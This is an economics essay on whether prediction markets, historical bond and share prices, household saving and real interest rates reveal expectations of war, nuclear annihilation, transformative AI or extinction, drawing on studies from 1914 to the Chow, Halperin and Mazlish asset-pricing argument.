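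A single figure can also obscure deep disagreement among forecasters. In October 2024, 70 forecasters had answered the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, where AGI means AI that matches human abilities in general. Their median forecast was 1%, but the mean was 13.2%. Most thought extinction very unlikely, and a minority must have thought it quite likely.

Points don't remove the problem of collecting. Under a common scoring rule, a forecaster who reports a probability f earns log(1 − f) if the event doesn't happen and log(f) if it does. Normally she does best by reporting what she believes. But she will never receive the second score if the event is extinction, so if d is her true estimate, the score she can expect to enjoy is

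(1 − d) × log(1 − f)

This is highest when f is zero, whatever the value of d. Anyone who reports more than zero cares about something other than her score, such as honesty or warning others.

Play-money markets have the same flaw. A commenter on Kendiukhov's list called them "mana-weighted polls". Manifold advertises that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability, but that record comes from questions where people would survive either outcome.

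Traders who think 14% is far too high have little reason to correct it. NO shares cost 86 mana for every 100 they pay in 2100, a return of about 0.2% a year. If Manifold paid enough interest to make up for the wait, traders who wanted mana would buy NO shares until the price of extinction reached zero, even if they thought extinction was likely.

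## How did markets and savers react to earlier threats of war and annihilation?

Investors have traded through wars and a nuclear crisis that threatened their payoffs less completely than extinction would. A bondholder in London in 1914 could expect to outlive a European war. During the Second World War, some governments disappeared while their creditors survived in neutral countries. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, a nuclear war might have killed both borrowers and lenders. If prices reflect forecasts only because investors expect to collect, prices should reveal less about dangers that fewer people would survive.

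### London in July 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand of Austria-Hungary. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia a month later, and by 4 August Germany, Russia, France and Britain were fighting too. In *Earning from History?*, Niall Ferguson (2008) looked for signs that investors in London, then the world's largest capital market, had expected war. He found very few before the last week of July.

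| Government bond | Yield, 26 June | Yield, 24 July | Yield, 31 July | Fall in price by end of 1914 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British | 3.33% | 3.33% | 3.55% | 9.3% |
| French | 3.59% | 3.69% | 3.64% | 13.2% |
| Russian | 4.13% | 4.13% | 4.24% | 8.8% |
| German | 3.90% | 3.95% | 4.11% | no figure |
| Austrian | 4.71% | 5.00% | 5.13% | 23% |

Ferguson (2005), in *Political Risk and the International Bond Market*, notes a widespread belief before 1914 that a great war would have drastic consequences for financial markets. *The Economist* thought it obvious that governments would have to borrow heavily and that interest rates would rise. So if yields stayed flat, it was most likely because investors thought war was improbable.

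It is harder to say how improbable investors thought war was. These British bonds had no repayment date, so their yield was the fixed interest divided by the price. If investors expected war to cut the price by 9.3%, as much as it had fallen by December, then a rise of ten percentage points in the chance of war would have lowered the price by 0.9% and raised the yield by 0.03 points. The yield had moved by 0.05 points in one quiet week in June, so nobody could have told such a small rise from ordinary movement. On the same assumption, the yield would have risen by about 0.16 points if investors had come to see a 50% chance of war, and it did not rise that much before the last week of July.

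Austrian bonds gave some warning of war, unlike British bonds, because a war would reduce their value more. Their yield rose from 4.65% to 4.94% in the week to 17 July, so their price fell by roughly 6%. Given their eventual loss of 23%, that fall would fit a rise of about 25 percentage points in the probability of a wider war. This estimate is crude because a small war with Serbia would also have hurt Austrian bonds, and nobody in July knew how large the loss would be.

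Someone who foresaw the First World War could have made money from it. By 1920, British government bonds had lost 46% of their value after inflation, even counting interest. A British investor who moved everything into leading American shares just before the war would have been 47% ahead on average between 1914 and 1923. A speculator who sold bonds short in June 1914 would have been right within weeks but would have had to wait months for her money. The London Stock Exchange closed on 31 July and stayed closed until January, and trades already made there didn't settle until 18 November. The British government also let most debtors postpone payment for a month, and later extended the delay into the autumn. But the speculator would have been alive to receive her money, in a country that still enforced contracts, so she had a real incentive to get the forecast right.

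Ferguson therefore takes the flat yields as evidence about the war itself. He argues that if a series of mounting crises had made it look highly probable, as historians describe, some of the best-informed people in the world would have noticed at the time. He also doubts that they had a probability in mind. He quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating the chance of a European war. Prices would look the same whether investors put the chance at 2% or had no idea and carried on as before.

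Other investors had begun to act by the time Keynes wrote this. German bonds started falling in London almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and French bonds followed in 1935. Shares in Vickers, Britain's biggest arms maker, rose fivefold between 1933 and 1936. Gold and dollars drained out of the Bank of England during 1938. Ferguson concludes that investors had learned from 1914 and priced in the Second World War at least a year ahead.

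Investors still chose the wrong assets. The lesson of 1914 was to move money from Britain to America, but between 1939 and 1948 British shares averaged 50% above their 1938 value, after inflation and with dividends reinvested, while American shares averaged only 25% above theirs. The economist Barry Eichengreen, in a published reply to Ferguson, suggests that British prices had already fallen in anticipation and had less far left to fall. Investors can foresee a disaster correctly and still misjudge what each asset will be worth afterwards, a discouraging precedent for inferring beliefs about AI from a single group of shares.

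### When the borrower disappears

The Second World War offers a cleaner test, because one market for the bonds of several warring governments stayed open and mostly free of controls. Frey and Kucher (2000), in *History as Reflected in Capital Markets*, studied bonds of Germany, Austria, France, Belgium and Switzerland that traded on the Swiss exchange between 1933 and 1948. All were payable in Swiss francs, so a government couldn't shrink its debt by printing its own money, and the main risk to investors was that it wouldn't pay.

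Most studies of this kind are event studies, in which researchers choose dates and then check whether prices moved unusually around them. Frey and Kucher instead slid a three-year window along the monthly prices, looked for abrupt shifts in the average, and only then searched for an event to explain each shift. To isolate news about one country, they measured its bonds relative to an index of all the government bonds in the market.

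| Event | German | Austrian | French | Belgian | Swiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany annexes Austria, March 1938 | none | −46% | none | none | none |
| Germany invades Poland, September 1939 | −39% | −46% | −25% | −10% | +3% |
| Germany invades Belgium and France, May 1940 | not measured | none | −31% | −35% | +4% |
| Allies land in Normandy, June 1944 | none | none | +16% | +6% | none |
| Yalta conference, February 1945 | −34% | none | none | none | none |

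("None" means that the method found no abrupt shift. The French and Belgian figures for May 1940 compare prices before and after a halt in trading.)

The outbreak of war lowered the value of both sides' bonds, so investors weren't just betting on which side would win. Belgian bonds fell while Belgium was still neutral, eight months before Germany invaded. Germany's surrender in May 1945 had no visible effect on German bonds, presumably because investors had expected it for months. The decision at Yalta to demand total surrender and divide the country lowered their value more, since it threatened to leave no German government to pay bondholders. Frey and Waldenström (2007), in *Using Financial Markets to Analyze History*, added prices from Stockholm and found that investors had partly anticipated the invasion of Norway.

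Researchers who look for an event only after finding a shift in prices can too easily find a plausible explanation. Frey and Kucher attribute an 8% rise in German bonds in the summer of 1936 to the Berlin Olympics. That is possible, but every month in the 1930s contained something that might have moved prices. They could find no event to explain a 14% fall in French bonds in January 1946. The large moves at the outbreak of war and the annexation of Austria don't depend on such guesswork.

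These bond prices stayed informative because investors could still be repaid after the war. Belgium stopped paying interest in 1940 and France in November 1942, yet French bonds never fell below 20% of their face value. Buyers in Zurich would still pay for them because they thought a French state might return and honour the debt. France did honour its bonds, as did the other countries, though none of them made up the interest missed during the war. Belgian bonds were back at face value in 1946. German bonds rose from 17% of face value in December 1947 to almost 100% eight years later, a gain of about 25% a year before any interest.

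Holders of Russian bonds were less lucky. The Bolsheviks defaulted in February 1918. By then, according to Ferguson, a 1906 bond issue was trading below 45% of face value. In the 1920s these bonds still fetched around 20% because people hoped for a settlement, but by the 1930s they were almost worthless. Europeans who had lent to the Confederacy in the American Civil War also lost their money, since the Fourteenth Amendment voided its debts.

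A bond price of 20% of face value could reflect a one-in-five chance of full repayment or near-certainty of partial repayment, and the price alone can't distinguish the two. But buyers and sellers had good reason to consider which was more likely, because in all these cases the borrower was in danger of disappearing while the lender expected to survive. Even an investor who was sure that Germany would cease to exist could profit by selling its bonds in Zurich and spending the Swiss francs. Extinction would eliminate the lender and the exchange as well as the borrower.

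### Thirteen days in 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy announced this on television on the evening of the 22nd, and on the 28th the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Between those dates, Kennedy spoke of 200 million deaths if war broke out, and Khrushchev spoke of 500 million.

American share prices moved surprisingly little. Eichengreen reports that the Dow Jones index fell by 1.85% on the 22nd, on rumours before the speech, and by another 2% the next day. Time called the second fall the biggest in four months and reported selling in London, Frankfurt, Tokyo and Johannesburg, a rush into gold, and higher futures prices for sugar, grain, copper and rubber. Shares had recovered most of their losses by the end of the crisis. Market Monetarist's *The Cuban missile crisis never happened* (2014)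 notes that the broader S&P 500 index was flat over the thirteen days, and suggests that the history books may therefore exaggerate the danger.

Burdekin and Siklos (2022), in *Armageddon and the Stock Market*, looked more closely for a reaction. American prices do show a statistical break on 23 October, though the fall that day was smaller than several earlier the same year. They also examined the worst 1% of daily returns. On those days, greater uncertainty in the United States was associated with significantly larger losses in American and Canadian shares and, somewhat less consistently, in Mexican ones. So investors did react, but 1% of a year's trading is only two or three days, and the result doesn't give a probability of nuclear war. Burdekin and Siklos think that investors considered nuclear war very unlikely, and that years of weapons tests and doomsday talk had made the crisis less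 shocking.

One explanation Ferguson considers is that the public didn't know that American bombers had gone to the highest level of alert short of war, or that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons they might have used against an invasion. Eichengreen doubts that people knew so little. He was a child when his parents woke him the morning after Kennedy's speech, and he remembers seeing in their faces that they understood how serious it was. Ferguson agrees that ignorance isn't enough, and prefers the explanation that the consequences of a nuclear war were so far beyond business calculation that investors were best advised to carry on as usual.

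A more exact version of this argument works even if investors take the possibility of annihilation seriously. Annihilation would make cash as worthless as shares, so fearing it gives investors no reason to swap shares for cash. A flat share index is therefore compatible with any probability of total annihilation.

The falls of 22 and 23 October must then have come from fears of something short of total destruction. If investors expected a limited war to halve share prices but leave money useful, a 2% fall would mean that they thought its probability had risen by about four percentage points. The rise would be smaller if survivors would be desperate for money, since investors would then pay more to avoid the loss. The rush into gold and the higher sugar and copper prices also make sense only if people expected to live to use or sell these things.

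When the Korean War began in 1950, the Soviet Union had no more than five usable atomic bombs, so a third world war would have been fought mostly with conventional weapons. Investors prepared for a repeat of the Second World War. The Dow fell from 224 to 214, or about 4.5%, and buyers bid up copper-mining shares because they expected rearmament to cause inflation. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which could have killed far more people, stocks had two daily falls that together came to a little under 4%. Two episodes are limited evidence, but they roughly fit the idea that investors react to the share of a danger that they might survive.

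Nuclear risk after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is even harder to detect in share prices, because energy costs, sanctions and rising interest rates were moving markets at the same time. Even if many investors had shared the strategist Peter Berezin's estimate of a 10% chance that civilisation would end within a year, it would not have changed how shares compared with cash.

Hélène Rey, the other economist who replied to Ferguson, doubted the explanation that markets had stayed calm because a nuclear war was too terrible to be worth pricing or hedging against. She pointed out that most economic models would probably predict that people who really believed the world might end would run down their savings.

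### Did people who feared nuclear war save less?

Saving has an advantage over asset prices as evidence because households that fear catastrophe can act on that fear by spending more. They don't need anyone to take the other side of a trade, agree with them later or honour a contract. Economists have tested whether fear of war made people save less during the Cold War.

Slemrod's *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986) first looks at the United States after 1945, adding a measure of how threatened the public felt to a standard equation for explaining the saving rate. One measure was the Doomsday Clock, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' rating of the danger in minutes to midnight. An earlier version, *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), reports a large and statistically significant effect on private saving in every test, though Slemrod didn't regard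 this as conclusive.

He was right to be cautious, because the clock changes rarely. It stood at two minutes to midnight in 1953, seven in 1960 and twelve in 1963, and it did not move during the Cuban missile crisis. Several decades of data therefore contain only a handful of readings, and many other things that affect saving, such as pensions, taxes and the age of the population, were also changing gradually. With so few changes in the clock, the effect of one of these other factors can easily appear in an equation as an effect of the clock.

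Slemrod then compared countries in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990), using Gallup surveys from twenty rich countries between 1981 and 1984. After controlling for other influences on saving, he found that countries where more people expected a world war saved less. An extra 10% of the population expecting one was associated with a net private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower.

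That number is suspiciously large. If only the extra 10% of people changed their behaviour, and they earned average incomes, each would have had to cut saving by 41% of their income to lower the national rate by 4.1 points. In the earlier example, the best plan for an investor with a 50% chance of dying in five years' time was to raise spending by about a third, and few of Gallup's respondents can have been that frightened or planned that carefully. The estimate makes more sense if the survey answers reflect a milder fear across the whole population. The answers may instead reflect general gloom or distrust of government, which could also lead people in some countries to save less. Twenty countries are too few to rule out many such explanations.

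Data on individuals partly avoid this problem, because two people in the same country face the same taxes and pension system. In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1993), Russett and Slemrod used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who reported more fear of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and more likely to be drawing down their savings. They also planned to save less relative to their saving at the time. These links remained after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

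The psychological controls matter most. Someone who is anxious or fatalistic may both expect a war and save nothing, without the expectation affecting their saving. Survey questions measure such traits imperfectly, so some of this effect probably remains in the results. A stronger test would follow the same people as their fears rose and fell. The paper's title suggests that saving should increase as the Cold War ends, but comparing frightened and calm people in 1990 can't show that saving increased.

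Burdekin and Siklos cite a 2017 study by Raschky and Wang, which found that births rose nine months after the Cuban missile crisis in states close to Cuba, by nearly 0.2 children per thousand women in Florida. Raschky and Wang see this as a sign that people cared less about the future when they thought they might die. The location of the increase supports this interpretation, because a general change in American habits wouldn't have been concentrated near Cuba. But the effect is tiny, and couples who stayed at home to follow the news might have produced it even if they cared about the future as much as before.

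All the saving studies find that greater fear of nuclear war went with lower saving. People who expect to survive a disaster in poverty have a reason to save more, as in models of rare disasters. If those who feared nuclear war saved less because of it, they must have been thinking mostly of death, or of losing whatever they had saved. Slemrod suggested in 1982 that the same fear might also affect asset prices and the gap between short-term and long-term interest rates. But if his estimates are roughly right, the fear changed how much people saved even when they would never have sold a share over the Cuban missile crisis.

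### Insurance against an American default

A credit default swap is insurance on a borrower's debt. The buyer pays the seller a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. Traders can buy this insurance on US government debt. Its price is affected by a milder version of the problem with insuring against the end of the world, because a US default might also bankrupt the banks that sold the insurance. Contracts on US debt usually pay in euros, because a buyer would not want to be compensated in the currency of a government that had just defaulted.

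Suppose cover against default costs 0.40% a year and is expected to pay 40 cents on the dollar if a default occurs. An outsider who divides the price by the expected payout would estimate a 1% chance of default each year. As with the catastrophe contracts discussed earlier, she should also allow for s, the chance that the seller can pay, and m, the value of a dollar after a default relative to its value otherwise.

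| Chance that the seller pays (s) | Relative value of a dollar (m) | Yearly chance of default implied by a 0.40% premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.0% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2.0% |

In *A Macrofinance View of U.S. Sovereign CDS Premiums*, Chernov, Schmid and Schneider (2020) ask why the premiums for insurance against a U.S. government default stayed high after the 2008 financial crisis. They consider whether the premiums could reflect the risk of a fiscal default, in which the government can no longer balance its books by raising taxes or letting inflation shrink its debts. In their model, such defaults happen in bad times, so buyers pay well over the expected loss for protection. When fitted to American data, the model produces premiums similar to the observed ones, which shows only that the risk of fiscal default is a possible explanation for them.

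A dispute in Congress over the debt limit might explain part of them. If Congress refused to raise the limit, the Treasury might pay some interest a few days late, which could count as a default. The payout on a swap generally depends on the market price of the cheapest bond that qualifies. In July 2026 the thirty-year bond sold in August 2020 traded at around 48 cents on the dollar, only because its interest rate was so low. The buyer of a swap might therefore collect about 52 cents, even if the delay cost bondholders almost nothing. A rising premium may thus mean that traders expect such a dispute.

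We can't infer the risk of extinction from the swap's premium. The buyer pays premiums only while she is alive, and the seller pays out only if both are alive, so an added risk of extinction reduces the value of the premiums and the payout by about the same proportion. The premium they agree on therefore hardly changes.

### Markets that left no record

Historical tests of how well prices forecast disasters have to rely on markets that survived. Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995), in *Survival*, showed how badly this can mislead. Suppose two share markets both return 4% a year on average, but one is safe from closure and the other has a 2% chance each year of a revolution or invasion that wipes investors out. To average 4%, the dangerous market has to return 6.1% in the years without a disaster. If it happens to survive a century, its records will show 6.1% throughout, and a historian may conclude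 that investors there earned an extra two percentage points a year for bearing a risk that never materialized.

Much of what economists know about shares comes from the United States, which neither lost a world war nor had a revolution in the twentieth century, so the record probably owes something to luck in surviving. Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, assembled share prices from 39 markets, including several that closed for years or for good. Between 1921 and 1996, American shares rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, compared with a median of 0.8% for the other countries. Differences in economic growth explain some of the gap, so luck can't account for all of it.

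Surviving records also contain too many recoveries, because a market that comes close to destruction either rebounds or closes and drops out of the data. This bias affects even the German bonds in Zurich, since a successor government eventually paid. The trader in Art Cashin's story who advised buying on news of the missiles has been right after every nuclear crisis so far, but no one would have survived to record a crisis that ended in extinction.

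The bias can be corrected for a single country. When the Bolsheviks closed the St Petersburg exchange, people elsewhere still had its old price lists, so researchers can include the losses in the average. Nobody could do that after an extinction. Suppose the true chance of extinction is 1% a year, and investors who know this demand a real interest rate of 3% instead of 2%. Humanity then has about a 37% chance of surviving for a hundred years. If it does, an economist looking back will see a century of interest rates raised by one point for a catastrophe that never happened, and will probably conclude that investors worried too much, even though their forecast was exactly right.

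## What should interest rates do if investors expect transformative AI or extinction?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish suggested selling bonds short in a January 2023 post, but they mainly asked whether interest rates were high enough for the future that many people in AI expected. Real rates should have been high if investors foresaw either extinction or very fast growth, but real rates on thirty- to fifty-year bonds were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the bond market was badly wrong.

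In November they turned the post into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), with a large cross-country test of whether expected growth raises interest rates. They have since revised it, and Andrews and Farboodi describe a June 2026 version with the same core argument. To judge that argument, we need to know how much each belief should raise yields.

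### The parts of a real interest rate

A riskless bond costs the average discount factor over its life. Take a bond that pays one unit of consumption in h years, and let S be the chance that humanity survives that long. Then

price = e^(−ρh) × S × E[(consumption in h years / consumption today)^(−γ)]

Here ρ is impatience as a yearly rate (the earlier β of 0.97 corresponds to a ρ of about 3%). The exponent γ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption. It is the power that earlier examples used for marginal utility, so it equals 2 if marginal utility falls with the square of consumption. The average E covers only the futures in which people survive.

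The yield is −ln(price)/h if interest compounds continuously, which makes it slightly lower than an annual yield. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²v

The second term, δ = −ln(S)/h, is the hazard rate of extinction, or the chance per year that it happens given that it hasn't yet. Expected consumption growth is g, and the variance of yearly growth is v. The last term is exact if growth is lognormal and independent from year to year.

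Frank Ramsey derived the growth term, γg, in 1928, and economists still call r = ρ + γg the Ramsey rule. The term reflects consumption smoothing, the preference for even consumption over time. People who expect to be richer want to spend some of their future income now, so lenders can charge them higher interest. Menahem Yaari showed in 1965 that a consumer who may die discounts the future for the risk of dying as well as out of ordinary impatience. Chow and colleagues apply Yaari's term to the risk that everyone dies at once.

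The last term reflects precautionary saving, the extra saving people do because the future is uncertain. Ordinary fluctuations in growth have little effect on it. If growth typically strays from its average by two percentage points and γ is 2, the term lowers the interest rate by 0.08 points. Uncertainty about the long-run growth rate matters more because an error in that rate compounds every year. If investors' estimate could easily be wrong by one point, the ten-year interest rate falls by 0.2 points and the thirty-year rate by 0.6.

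In some economic models, growth and interest rates are not linked. But in every model that Chow and colleagues review, a higher risk of death for everyone raises interest rates.

### What a chance of extinction adds

The hazard term is easy to calculate, because it depends on nothing except the chance of survival and the length of the bond.

| Chance of extinction before the bond pays | Added to a ten-year yield | Added to a thirty-year yield |
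|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 points | 0.03 points |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 2.23 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 6.93 | 2.31 |

A given chance of extinction within the next ten years adds three times as much to the ten-year yield as to the thirty-year yield, because the ten-year lender has only a third as many years in which to earn compensation for it. Someone who sees a 20% risk in the next ten years and none afterwards should want about 2.2 percentage points more on a ten-year bond but only 0.7 more on a thirty-year one. If she thinks the same risk falls entirely between years ten and thirty, the ten-year yield shouldn't change, but the thirty-year yield should still rise by 0.7 points and the implied rate for lending from year ten to year thirty by 1.1.

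Most of these increases would be hard to notice. The ten-year real yield rose by a quarter of a point in four trading days in November 2026, and the thirty-year real yield rose by two points during 2022. If investors slowly came to believe there was a 10% chance of extinction within thirty years, the extra 0.35 points would be hard to distinguish from such movements. Even a 50% chance would raise the thirty-year yield by about as much as it rose in 2022. Only large probabilities within about ten years would stand out. If investors saw a 50% chance of extinction by 2036, the ten-year real yield should be about seven points higher, and Chow and colleagues found no real rate above 5% in their data.

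### What a boom adds

Chow and colleagues set the threshold for very fast growth at 30% a year, roughly ten times the normal rate. If γ is 1 and impatience is 1% a year, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% raises the real interest rate from 3% to 31%. But this assumes that investors are certain of the boom and that it starts immediately.

Doubt reduces the effect enormously. Suppose consumption normally grows by 1.8% a year, and that growth will jump to 30% in ten years' time and stay there. After thirty years people would be 133 times richer than without the boom, so a dollar would be worth 1/133 as much to them. If investors are sure of this, the thirty-year yield rises by 16.3 points. If they think it has a 50% chance, one might expect half of that, about eight points. But a bond's price is an average of discount factors, not of yields:

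0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1/133) = 0.504

The bond loses just under half its value, and its yield rises by only 2.3 percentage points. Investors still pay for the 50% chance that there is no boom and a dollar keeps its usual value.

| Chance | Added to the thirty-year yield by extinction | Added by a boom from year ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 points | 0.35 points |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 2.31 | 2.29 |
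| 90% | 7.68 | 7.46 |

The two columns are nearly equal because a dollar would be worth almost nothing to investors after either transformative AI or extinction. A thirty-year bond therefore mostly measures how likely investors think it is that neither will happen.

A boom takes time to make a dollar worthless, though, so it raises yields on shorter bonds by less than the same chance of extinction would. Suppose investors see a 50% chance that 30% growth will begin within ten years, with the same chance in each year. Many of those booms would start shortly before a ten-year bond matures, so people would not yet be much richer when it pays. The ten-year yield would rise by about 4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for the same chance of extinction.

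Modest accelerations in growth affect yields more as one would expect. With γ equal to 1, the yield would rise by two points if investors became sure that AI would raise growth from 1.8% to 3.8%. A 45% chance of extinction over thirty years would raise it by the same amount. A two-point rise in long rates could therefore reflect either a fairly ordinary productivity boom or a roughly even chance of extinction.

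### From AI timelines to bond yields

Chow and colleagues used a simple model to work out what published forecasts of AI implied for interest rates. They first used yearly probabilities from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated when computers would become powerful enough for transformative AI. The probability is 2% a year until 2030, 3% until 2036, and 4% until 2052. If transformative AI arrives in the model, there is a 15% chance that it kills everyone and an 85% chance that annual growth jumps to 30%. Otherwise, growth stays at 1.8%.

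The model gives a thirty-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI is impossible. Raising the chance that transformative AI kills everyone from zero to 100% moves the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Cotra's probabilities leave a 37% chance of no transformative AI by the end of 2052. If its arrival means extinction, the average extinction risk is −ln(0.37)/30, or 3.3% a year, which compounds with the base rate of 2.8% to give 6.3%.

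| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | 3 |
| 50% by 2032, then the same yearly chance | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027, then the same yearly chance | 13.0 |

The actual thirty-year rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were decisively rejecting the scenarios in the last two rows and probably didn't believe Cotra's forecast either. When they added a 20% chance that the economy would stagnate by 2053, the effect of Cotra's forecast fell to 2.1 percentage points, which they still thought was too large to be hidden.

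The last two rows depend heavily on what investors expect if transformative AI hasn't arrived by the forecast date. An investor who sees a 50% chance of it by 2032, and the same yearly chance afterwards, has only a 12.5% chance left of seeing none by 2052. Another investor might also say 50% by 2032 but think that if current methods haven't worked by then, they probably never will. Her chance of no transformative AI by 2052 might be close to 50%, in which case the thirty-year rate should rise by no more than about 2.3 points. The first investor expects nearly three times that effect, even though their ten-year forecasts are the same. Ten-year yields are a better test of ten-year forecasts than thirty-year yields because they don't depend on what people believe about the 2040s.

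The model also predicts a real rate of 2.8% with no AI at all, 1.2 points above the actual rate. Chow and colleagues reply that economists know about this fault, that other forces such as precautionary saving would lower the rate, and that only the difference between two runs of the model matters. That is reasonable for tracking changes in yields. But inferring investors' beliefs from a single day's yield requires knowing what the yield would have been without those beliefs, and an error of 1.2 points is as large as the effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

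A British government bond shows how large such errors can be. In autumn 2021 the UK sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%. If the bond made a single payment at the end, buyers would get back about £30 of purchasing power in 2071 for every £100 they paid. Impatience, growth and extinction all push the rate above zero, so precautionary saving or something outside the formula must have pulled it down by more than 2.4 points. A force that strong could hide the effect of a substantial fear of extinction.

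The case against very short timelines is stronger. The ten-year real yield was 2.9% in November 2026. If investors saw a 50% chance of extinction by 2036, everything else in the rate would have to add up to −4%. For a 50% chance of a boom, it would have to add up to about −1.2%. Ten-year real yields fell below −1% during the pandemic, so −1.2% isn't impossible, but it would mean that underlying rates had returned to their lowest levels without anyone noticing.

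Chow and colleagues trust bond prices partly because share prices have revealed surprising things before. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, investors seem to have identified the company responsible before any definitive information was public. In 1954, after hydrogen bomb tests were announced, shares in lithium producers rose by 461%, while shares in producers of what the post calls other radioactive metals were flat. The economist Armen Alchian correctly inferred that the bomb contained lithium. But the people who built the bomb knew what was in it, and nobody has comparable knowledge of when transformative AI will arrive. These cases are therefore evidence that share prices can reflect secret information, not that investors are good at long-range forecasting.

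### Does expected growth raise real rates?

The argument requires expected growth to affect long-term real rates in practice as well as in theory. The November 2023 paper tests this with about thirty years of surveys by the company Consensus Economics, which asks professional forecasters in 89 countries for their ten-year expectations of growth and inflation.

Chow and colleagues measured real rates in two ways. For fourteen countries, they used yields on inflation-linked bonds (TIPS and their foreign equivalents). For a much larger group, they subtracted forecasters' expected inflation from the yield on an ordinary ten-year bond. The table shows how many percentage points the real rate rose, on average, for each extra point of expected growth.

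| Comparison | Linked bonds, GDP growth | Linked bonds, consumption growth | Ordinary bonds, GDP growth | Ordinary bonds, consumption growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Change since last survey | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Change over two years | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Change over five years | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

All sixteen estimates are positive, and fifteen are statistically significant at the 5% level. Chow and colleagues trust the comparisons of changes most, because their adjustments for default and expected inflation make the level of real rates imprecise. The twelve estimates from those comparisons average 0.53. In the simplest version of the theory, this number is γ, so a one-point rise in expected growth would raise the real rate by about half a point, which is half the effect the 2023 model assumed.

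However, expected growth explains only between 1% and 10% of the variation in rate changes. The test can therefore support the claim that expected growth moves rates in the predicted direction, but it doesn't show that rates are a precise guide to expected growth.

The adjustment for default is a weak point. Many of the countries are poor, and their bonds have higher yields partly because the countries might default. Chow and colleagues estimated the yearly chance of default from the price of credit default swaps, assuming that lenders recover 60% of their money, and subtracted that chance from the yield. This subtracts too much, because lenders who recover 60% lose only 40%. If a swap costs 1% a year, the implied chance of default is about 2.5% a year, and they would subtract all 2.5 points even though the expected loss is only about one point. They report that the results remain significant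 and in the same direction when they subtract the swap price instead. But they also say that some adjustment is essential, so the finding depends on separating default risk from the rest of the yield, which is hard to do.

The test doesn't establish causation either. A financial crisis, for example, might lower both growth forecasts and real yields. The paper proposed using announcements of new patents, which should raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to interest rates, but that part was unfinished in November 2023.

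A second test compares real yields with the growth that followed. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields on inflation-linked bonds came before faster growth over the next ten years. The American and British data show the same pattern over fifteen and twenty years. But each country has only about thirty years of data, or about three separate decades. Chow and colleagues fitted a line to the data anyway, while warning that this took the data "far too seriously". On that line, a real yield of 1.6% in the United States corresponded to growth of 2.6% a year over the following decade, and a yield of −0.2% in Britain corresponded to growth of 0.7%. The American yield of 2.9% in November 2026 would correspond to growth of about 4% a year until 2036, which would be remarkable but far below 30%.

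### Why other economists found no link

Andrews and Farboodi list several earlier studies that found a weak or negative relationship between growth and real rates, including Hamilton and colleagues (2016), Lunsford and West (2019), and Rogoff and colleagues (2024). They attribute the difference to those studies' use of shorter-term interest rates, other measures of expected inflation, or both.

Short-term rates are a problem because a central bank can move them. When it raises its rate to fight inflation, the real rate also rises because prices and wages adjust slowly, and the economy slows. High real rates therefore come with low growth in data covering a few years. Over ten or twenty years, prices have time to adjust, and the effect of growth on saving should become visible. Mixing short-run and long-run data could easily produce a correlation near zero between growth and real rates.

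Calculating a real rate also requires an estimate of the inflation people expected. Lunsford and West, like many others, estimated it with a statistical model based on past inflation. In September 2023 American inflation was 3.7% and falling quickly. Such a model would forecast 3.7% for the next year, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%, so it would make the real rate look one percentage point too low. Random errors of this kind weaken a correlation but don't usually reverse it. They could explain a negative correlation only if they were larger when growth was high. Otherwise, it would need another explanation.

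Interest rates in very old data include compensation for the risk of default. One long series shows real rates rising sharply during the Napoleonic Wars, which Chow and colleagues think reflects lenders' fear of not being repaid. The newsletter article *another look at the long term trend* discusses a study with data from before 1694, which found that high growth tended to coincide with low real rates, but found no long-run link between the two. If lending has become safer over the centuries while economies have grown faster, we would expect to see roughly this pattern even if higher expected growth raised riskless rates.

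Other contrary evidence is harder to dismiss because it also comes from forecasts. The San Francisco Fed's *Does Slower Growth Imply Lower Interest Rates?* reports that private forecasters lowered their expectations of long-run American growth without lowering their projections of the long-run real short-term rate. They may have expected something else to push rates up, or they may not have used the Ramsey rule at all. This is only one episode in one country, whereas Chow and colleagues had hundreds of observations, but it suggests that professionals don't automatically connect growth with interest rates.

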